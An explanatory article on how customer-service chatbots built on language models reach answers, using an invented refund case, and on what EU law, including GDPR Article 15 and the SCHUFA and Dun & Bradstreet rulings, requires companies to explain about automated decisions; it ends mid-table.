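# Explaining AI chatbots to customers and regulators: what the law requires and what can be known about a model's output

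## How a customer-service chatbot produces an answer

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language. Programmers scripted older chatbots to match set phrases with set replies. Newer ones run on a large language model, which is software that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies use chatbots to answer questions, give advice and refuse requests. Customers who are refused often want to know why, and regulators and courts sometimes ask too. Laws in the European Union and the United States require companies to give reasons for certain decisions. Researchers have several methods for working out what led a model to an output, but what these methods can find depends on how the chatbot produces its answers.

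Two companies are usually involved in running a chatbot. The provider develops the language model or the system around it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are providers. The deployer, such as a bank or an airline, offers the system to its customers. OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer" in its technical documents. Typically, the deployer's software sends text over the internet to the provider's servers and gets text back.

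### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented. An internet company rents a language model for its help chat, which makes it the deployer in the terms just given. A customer who paid a €60 set-up fee types, "I cancelled my order after 20 days. Can I have the set-up fee back?" Last spring the company extended the refund period from 14 days to 30, so this customer should get the money. But nobody removed the old policy page from the documents that the chatbot searches. The search brings up the old page instead of the new one, and the chatbot refuses. When the company's engineers repeatedly give the model the same input, including the old page, it refuses in nine runs out of ten and grants the refund in the other.

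In the second case, the same customer asks to pay for a €480 router in twelve instalments. The company's software requests the customer's score from a credit agency, which returns 540. The company requires at least 600, so the software declines the plan. The language model only puts the refusal into a polite sentence.

### The refund request, step by step

The model's input begins with the system prompt, the deployer's instructions for every conversation, which customers usually never see. The internet company's system prompt contains the line "Answer refund questions from the policy pages supplied, and make no exceptions." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company intends its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source and authority. A deployer's instructions are sent as "developer" messages, which take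 priority over the customer's messages when they conflict. OpenAI reserves the "system" role for its own messages.

A system prompt is ordinary prose, and models don't always follow it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote policies for 30 made-up companies into system prompts and sent nine models requests that each touched at least two policies, such as one that permits product descriptions and another that forbids medical advice. The models mishandled 33.1% of the requests. When the researchers tested the same policies one at a time on five of the models, error rates were 2.4% to 4.2%, compared with 16% to 49% for the combined requests. They chose combinations likely to cause trouble, so the figures overstate the error rate in everyday traffic. Still, 47.6% of the 1,000 real chatbot conversations that people labelled for the study involved more than one policy.

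Before the customer's message or any other text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT conversation that grows too long loses some of its content before the model processes it, and the user may not know which parts are missing.

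The chatbot's software then searches the company's documents and adds what it finds to the input, a step called retrieval. One way to search is by shared keywords. Another is to convert the question and each page into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and pick the pages whose lists are closest to the question's. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-service system that runs one keyword search and two searches by meaning, merges the results and has a second model re-rank them. In a diagnostic test on 309 customer queries, the right help article was among the top 50 results 97% of the time but in first place only 56% of the time. Replacing the language model that made the final choice changed the accuracy of that choice by less than one percentage point. The steps before the language model's choice therefore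 did much to determine the reply in that system.

This kind of search has trouble weeding out old pages. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", the two versions are almost equally similar to a customer's question, and the search cannot tell them apart without information about dates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) proposes a store of facts in which a new value automatically retires the old one. On four tests with changing facts, it reached 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. The internet company has no such store. Its old page is titled "Cancelling your order" and its new one "Changing your mind", so the old page came first because the customer wrote "cancelled".

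A single outdated document in a chatbot's input can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms, and tested models only on questions they had answered correctly without the document. In a comparison using about fifty questions per model, adding the document made 30% of a Llama model's answers wrong and 37% of a Qwen model's. An added instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Greater knowledge gave little protection. GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong after seeing one old document, though it had answered them all correctly without it. Putting dates in the input helped only a little, but stating plainly when the old advice had stopped applying led the larger models to the right answer almost every time.

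The refund case is in one way worse than these experiments. A model may well have learned current medical advice during training, but it is unlikely to have learned one internet company's refund period, so it probably has no correct answer to give instead of the old one. The company's instruction to answer from the supplied pages makes the old answer even more likely.

The model may also need facts about the customer, so the deployer gives it tools, which are programs it can call by generating a message in a set format. The surrounding software runs the program, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model generates a marker that ends its turn. In the refund case, the model calls a tool that looks up the order and returns the dates and the €60 payment. A second tool pays out refunds. In the nine runs that end in refusal, the model refuses by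 writing a few sentences and not calling the second tool.

Many current models also generate reasoning text before the answer, and this text influences the answer. OpenAI's guide for developers says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI charges the deployer for these tokens but does not provide the text, and the deployer cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, that model's reasoning is also returned blank unless the deployer asks for a summary. Whether reasoning text reveals the true causes of an answer is contested.

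### Drawing the answer token by token

By this point the input holds the system prompt, the customer's message, the old page, the order record and the reasoning text. The model turns all of it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The usual design for this computation is the transformer, which processes each token in the light of the others by taking weighted sums over them, layer after layer. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

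p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Suppose the reply so far ends with "We" and the only possible next tokens are "cannot" and "can", with scores of 2.2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "cannot" has a probability of 90%. At a temperature of 0.5 its probability is about 99%, and at 2 it is 75%.

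In a real reply, the outcome seldom depends on one word. A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, and the figure of nine in ten is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. The probability of each text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A token drawn early, perhaps in the reasoning text, can therefore change the probabilities of everything after it.

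Such variation shows up in tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested support chatbots on 97 tasks in a simulated bank with 698 policy and product documents and tools that change account records. The best system completed 25.5% of the tasks in a single trial, but no system completed more than 13.4% in all four trials. Language models also played the customers, so some of the variation came from them. A deployer cannot always reduce the randomness. Anthropic, for example, rejects requests to Claude Opus 5 that set a non-default temperature. Even when the randomness is switched off, repeated runs can differ.

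### What training fixes, and where the rule is missing

Everything described so far happens within seconds of the customer's message, but the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that turn input into scores, were set long before. In pre-training, engineers run the model over a vast amount of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In fine-tuning, they adjust them further, using example conversations and human judgements of good and bad replies. Because of fine-tuning, the model replies as an assistant, uses a polite tone and tends to put the deployer's instructions before the customer's wishes. The parameters stay the same for every customer until the provider releases a new version.

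Providers write down what they want from fine-tuning, but these written aims do not work like program code. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and no training process covers every situation that arises in real use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

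An engineer who searched the model's files for the rule "refuse this refund" would find only tables of numbers. The model also uses these numbers to produce recipes and translations, and it produces the refusal only when it applies them to this particular input. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) states that humans generally cannot understand how a model predicts the next token. The old page contains a 14-day rule, but nothing in the software compares 20 with 14 and returns "no". In the tenth run, the same page is in the input and the customer gets the refund.

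Deployers can put rules into code. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the language model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand over to a person, but ordinary code limits how often it may ask and controls the handover. In the instalment case, too, a line of code compares 540 with 600, and anyone with access to the software can find it.

### Several true answers to "why was I refused?"

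Suppose the customer in the refund case asks why the chatbot refused. The company could truthfully answer that the search fetched an old page, because the model would very probably have granted the refund if it had been given the new page. The company could also cite its instruction to make no exceptions, without which the model might have passed the request to a member of staff. The customer's wording mattered too. If the request had said "I changed my mind," the search would have found the new page. Training also mattered, since a model with different fine-tuning might have detected that the page was out of date and requested a newer one.

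Chance is also a true answer, but a more limited one. It explains why this customer was among the nine who were refused and not the one who got the money, but not the odds, which come from the page, the instruction, the wording and the training together. These answers are compatible, and which one is useful depends on who is asking. The company's engineers need to know about the page, because they can delete it. The customer may care only that the refusal was a mistake under the current policy.

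The list is shorter for the instalment plan. The score was 540 and the minimum was 600, and repeating the request with the same score gives the same result. A fuller explanation would require knowing how the agency calculated the score.

### Who can see what

Four kinds of people may put the question: the customer, the deployer's own staff, a regulator and a court. The companies involved hold different parts of the answer. In the refund case, where the model runs on the provider's servers, access looks like this:

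| Part of the process | Customer | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Yes | Yes | Receives them |
| System prompt | Usually not | Yes | Receives it |
| Retrieved policy page | Usually not | Yes, if it keeps records | Receives the text, but cannot tell that a newer page exists |
| Tool results | Sometimes | Yes | Receives them |
| Reasoning text | No | At most a summary | Yes |
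| Parameters | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI can add its own system messages, which deployers may not know about. According to OpenAI's reference for programmers, a deployer can request the document search results and the probabilities of the answer's tokens for a response that OpenAI has stored, but can get the reasoning only in encrypted form. A deployer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines also has the parameters and the raw reasoning text.

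A regulator or court starts with little more than the customer's complaint. What else it can learn depends on what the companies have kept and what the law lets it demand. If it questions only the internet company, it can get the system prompt and the old page, which are enough to find the mistake, but not the parameters or the raw reasoning. In the instalment case, it may have to question the credit agency, because the internet company may know the score but not how the agency calculated it.

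## What counts as an explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least five things, and a company may supply one when the customer or regulator wanted another. A notice tells customers that a machine is answering them. A general description sets out how the system works as a whole. A causal explanation identifies what led to one particular output. A justification shows that an outcome is right under a rule, whatever process produced it. Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to reverse the outcome.

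An invented case without any machine makes the differences easier to see. A shop gives refunds only to customers with a receipt, though the clerk at the returns desk often overlooks the rule. One day she dislikes a customer's accent and decides to refuse him as soon as he speaks. Then she notices that he has no receipt, and she tells him that the shop gives no refunds without one. Her reason is sound, but it was not her motive. The five kinds of explanation come out as follows for her refusal and for the chatbot's refusal of the €60 refund:

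| Kind of explanation | Chatbot's refusal | Clerk's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "You are chatting with an automated assistant." | Unnecessary, since the customer can see her |
| General description | The chatbot searches the policy pages and writes its answer from them | Clerks check the receipt and decide |
| Cause | The search fetched the old page with the 14-day limit | She disliked the customer's accent |
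| Justification | None, because the current policy allows 30 days and the customer cancelled after 20 | The shop requires a receipt and the customer had none |
| Recourse | Asking again in different words | Trying another clerk, with the receipt |

The notice and the general description are accurate, but neither identifies the mistake. The internet company could give both to every customer, including those who got the right answer.

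The old page caused the chatbot's refusal, but nothing justifies that refusal. The clerk had a justification, the missing receipt, but it did not cause her to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction for human action, between normative reasons, which justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit points out that a person can have either without the other. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief has a motivating reason but no normative one, while the clerk had a normative reason that did not motivate her. The distinction applies to a chatbot whether or not a language model has motives, because the causes of its output can take the place of motivating reasons.

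Recourse depends on what caused the decision. If the customer in the shop believes the clerk and comes back with his receipt, she may raise another objection. The chatbot's customer would probably have got the money by writing "I changed my mind," but could not have guessed that from the refusal. The refusal was wrong, so this customer has no reason to change anything and mainly needs a way to contest it. A company can check advice about recourse by changing the input as advised and running the system again.

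### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explanations of a system's functionality from explanations of a specific decision. The first kind covers the system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences, while the second covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. The paper's claim that EU data protection law gave people no right to an explanation of a specific decision predates the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

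They also distinguish explanations by timing. Before a decision, a company can normally explain only how the system functions. Afterwards it can also explain the decision. A credit scoring company, for example, can tell applicants in advance what types of data go into a score and how lenders use the score. Once it has scored an applicant, it can also tell her the score, the data about her that it considered and the weight each item received.

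Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for simple models that a company discloses in full, because people can then work out the reasons for a decision in advance. The rule for the instalment plan is simple enough to qualify. If the internet company published its minimum score of 600, a customer with 540 could predict the refusal and the reason for it. No general description would let a customer predict the refund decision and its reason in this way. Even someone who had read the system prompt and every policy page would have to run the search to learn which page came first, and would then know only that a refusal was likely.

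British guidance divides explanations by subject instead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* advises organisations on what to tell the people whom such decisions affect, and is under review because of a change in the law in 2025. One chapter, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, lists six types:

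- Rationale: the reasons that led to a decision, in non-technical language.
- Responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data: what data went into the decision, and how the system used it.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
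- Impact: how it considered the effects on the person and on society.

The guidance splits these types into process-based explanations, which show that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and outcome-based explanations, which clarify a specific result. In the refund case, an outcome-based data explanation would be the most useful because it would name the old policy page. A responsibility explanation would at least tell the customer who to contact.

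The rationale type combines kinds of explanation that the clerk's case separates. It includes how the system behaved to reach the outcome, which is a cause, and how its workings provide evidence for the decision, which is closer to a justification. The ICO also expects people to use a rationale to change their behaviour and get a better result next time, which is recourse. A company could therefore give a rationale like the clerk's, which is correct under the rule but omits the cause, and a customer could not tell that the cause was missing.

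### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, name the two qualities that customers may confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, this may be the worst case, since the judge's belief has legal consequences.

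Engineers can easily train an extra component on human-written explanations and use it to comment on a model's decisions. The component learns to write what people would find reasonable, but nothing guarantees that its text matches what the model did. Its text is one kind of post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate process produces after the model's output.

A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the rule. Suppose the chatbot had added to its refusal, "Our refund period is 14 days, and you cancelled after 20." This explanation is plausible. It is also fairly faithful, because the 14-day page did lead to the refusal, but it misstates the company's policy. The clerk's stated reason, by contrast, is correct but unfaithful.

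Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would follow the system when it was right and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

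Researchers can test an explanation by changing the input, for example by deleting the words the explanation marks as important, and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, so that people can decide whether it is faithful enough for their purpose.

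### How readers respond to explanations

People respond to the form of a reason even when the reason has no content. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

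Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. They asked 30 people to choose meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones (such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the app was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

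The questionnaire results were similar, with some advantage for real explanations. On a five-point scale, the median rating of the app as trustworthy was 3 without explanations and 4 with either empty or real ones. For the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations," the medians were 3 with no explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT.

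A much larger experiment used chatbot answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, with two possible answers, and help from an invented chatbot that they named Theta. They prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Some replies came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. "Explanation" here meant details that supported the answer, which makes it closer to a justification than to a cause. Participants gave the same answer as Theta this often:

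| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high in the top row because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the explanations did almost nothing to help them tell the two apart. Some explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with the self-contradictory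 replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

Sources worked better, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The links in the experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages, but in the refund case a link would have led to the old policy page, where a customer would have found the 14-day limit confirmed.

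Companies may still have reason to include explanations despite these figures. Participants got the most answers right with sources alone, but Theta was right only half the time. If people relied on a more accurate chatbot at the rates in the table, they would do better with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. People who got a wrong answer would be worse off, because the explanation would make them less likely to notice the error.

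The experiment tested whether readers could spot wrong answers, not whether they could spot unfaithful explanations. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the latter in a smaller study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its supporting details as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer, especially when the reply had numbered steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

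Explanations that look odd can lower trust. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A company that gave customers a faithful but strange explanation might therefore lose trust that it would have kept with a plausible but invented one.

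However, plausible explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who got "bogus" explanations, meaning plausible but unfaithful ones, were less likely to follow the AI, and people tended to go with their own intuition. Customers may be easier to persuade about an internet company's refund period, since they are less likely to have opinions about it than about songs.

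### The argument for justification

If customers cannot tell whether an account of the cause is faithful, it may be better to give them something they can check against a rule. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues for this with credit scoring as the example. The argument has three premises:

1. "Explanation" is a technical term that arose from the needs of AI developers and serves their requirements.
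2. Consumers who deal with a company need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. The raw results of technical explanation methods do not give consumers such knowledge, and neither does a bare statement that the company used AI.

Górski concludes that the right to an explanation in EU law must include a legal justification. The company should state the facts of the case and the relevant provisions of law and contract, and connect them to the result in a logical argument. Górski calls technical explanations alone "regulatory fiction", meaning that the company formally complies with transparency rules without any substantive effect.

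In support of the first and third premises, Górski cites studies in which lawyers read texts marked to show which fragments had mattered most to a model. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of the marks. Górski also borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. People expect a judge to give reasons that rest on law, not to disclose which neurons fired or what stray thoughts the judge had during a case. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert has decided, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit agency to the same standard. For the instalment plan, the company would have to do more than report the score of 540 and would need to defend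 its use of the score and the minimum of 600.

The ICO partly takes the same view. Its guidance with the Turing Institute says the primary aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person affected. Its newer draft guidance, *What rights do people have?* (2026), tells companies not to use overly technical explanations of algorithms or code. It recommends that they describe what information they use, why it is relevant, how they process it and what the likely effect is.

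The refund case also supports Górski's view. If the internet company had to justify the refusal under its current policy, its staff would look up the policy, find the 30-day period and pay the €60. They would not need to know why the chatbot had refused. A list of numbers showing how much each word of the request contributed to the output would have helped the customer much less.

But the third premise covers only raw technical results and bare notices. "The search fetched an outdated page" is a causal explanation, and a customer can understand it and act on it without mathematics. Górski also describes methods that produce statements such as "if you were 50 or younger, the bank would have approved your application", and notes that an applicant could use evidence of age discrimination in court. The premises therefore support giving consumers a justification in addition to a causal explanation,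 but not in place of one.

### When the justification is sound and the cause is not

The clerk's refusal would satisfy Górski's standard. She could state that the customer had no receipt, cite the shop's rule and draw the correct conclusion. The customer would not learn that she gives refunds to other people without receipts.

People can give false reasons for their decisions without realising it. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six studies of hiring and university admissions in which participants' choices depended on the candidates' gender or race. The participants justified these choices by inflating the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. They appeared unbiased to others and to themselves. Asking them for an honest justification would not have exposed the bias, because they believed the one they gave.

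Software can make such justifications easy to produce. Górski suggests that language models could write them from the details of a case and the results of technical explanation methods, and expects the text to be "seemingly convincing". Because language models sometimes invent facts, Górski would support them with a layer of logical rules. These rules might catch a false fact or a misapplied provision, but they would not catch a correct justification for a decision that had a different cause. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar extra component, whose text is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

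In one of Górski's own examples, the cause mattered most. Opaque risk-assessment tools in the Netherlands contributed to discriminatory treatment of families in childcare benefits cases, and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". To find this kind of discrimination, an investigator has to learn which facts about a family raised its risk score, and a well-argued letter to each family could leave those facts out.

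Regulators therefore ask for more than a company's own account. An article published by SCL, a British society for technology law, quotes guidance that lets a data protection authority make a company demonstrate how its system processes personal data if the authority doubts the company's account. The authority might do so if it suspected that an algorithm was using data without a legal basis or finding correlations that led to discrimination. In the shop, an investigator could compare how often the clerk refunds customers with different accents who have no receipt. With a chatbot, the investigator could send the same request many times under different names and compare the refusal rates.

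## The right to an explanation of an automated decision in European law

People in the European Union can demand an explanation when a machine alone has made an important decision about them. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, confirmed that it did. The case concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. Two newer laws, one on consumer credit and one on AI, add further rights.

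### The rules in the GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the instalment case, the internet company is the controller when it refuses the plan, and the credit agency is the controller when it calculates the score.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

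Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about automated decisions without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 gives people the right to ask for this information. All three articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

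None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, then lists the safeguards from Article 22 and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

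In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the right to an explanation did not exist, because lawmakers had put the explanation in the recital and left it out of Article 22. Wachter and colleagues also took the phrase about likely consequences to refer to the future, so a controller would only have to describe how its system generally worked.

The main counter-argument rests on the other rights in the GDPR. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted in BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), points out that people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors. By the same reasoning, a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the CJEU on its first major case about Article 22, took this side. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, he read Article 15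 as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

### When a credit score is a decision

That first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to offer a contract.

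In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It also relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by calculating a score when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

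If SCHUFA's scoring had not counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ information about the logic involved. The lender might have had to, but it could not have done so, because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by adding a human at the end of the process. If a bank employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the score, the agency still has to explain the score. The agency must also qualify for one of Article 22's three exceptions, because the CJEU read the article as prohibiting automated decisions in principle. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided an exception, which the German court seriously doubted.

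However, the outcome depends largely on how lenders use the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, notes that the judges took their description of the lenders' behaviour from the German court. A lender that treats the score as one factor among many, and often approves people with low scores, might not draw on it strongly enough for the ruling to apply.

### The €10 phone contract

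In the later case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The firm challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything further.

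An Austrian court ruled against the firm in October 2019. The firm had told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand how the score was calculated. The ruling became final, but the firm disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK then went to a second court.

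That court found strong signs that the firm's information was false. The score and other details that CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who said the firm had to disclose at least:

- the personal data about CK that it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
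- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the firm had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the information. Such a list could contain other people's personal data. The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

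### The procedure "actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU first examined the word "meaningful" in Article 15. The corresponding word suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then turned to the article's purpose, which is mainly to let people express a view on an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, and recital 71 mentions an explanation. The court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. This covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter and colleagues had distinguished.

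The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and understandable to the person, and she must be able to tell which of her data the controller used. The judges held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from this duty.

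The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The firm cannot cite equal weighting, however clear and fair it sounds, to explain a refusal that came from a different calculation. The CJEU held that if the Austrian court confirmed the mismatch, the firm would have to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it had given CK. A justification alone would not meet this standard either. If a machine refused a refund because of the customer's accent, as the clerk did, its owner could not satisfy Article 15 by citing the missing receipt.

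The judges also suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation would not require the firm to publish its formula. The judges did not hold that it would always be enough.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. The expert wanted CK to be able to check the firm's information, whereas the judges were more concerned that she could understand it. They did point to Article 15's separate right to a copy of one's data, including the credit profile the firm had created. With the profile, CK could compare what the firm had told her with what it had told the operator. But she would still have to trust the firm's account of how it derived the profile from her data, unless an authority or a court examined that account.

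### Trade secrets

Under the judgment, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access where it would compromise a business secret, because the balance depends on the individual case.

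This lets regulators check explanations that customers cannot. An authority could compare the secret formula with the firm's plain account of it and tell the customer whether they match, without disclosing the formula. The process may take a long time, though. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court found in CK's favour.

### Newer rights for borrowers and for people affected by AI

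Article 18(8) of the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had to apply theirs from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

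The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment is based on automated processing, the lender must also say so and mention the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

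The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a broader right in Article 86. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and COBALT, a law firm, names recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment among them. The three rights compare as follows:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
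|---|---|---|---|
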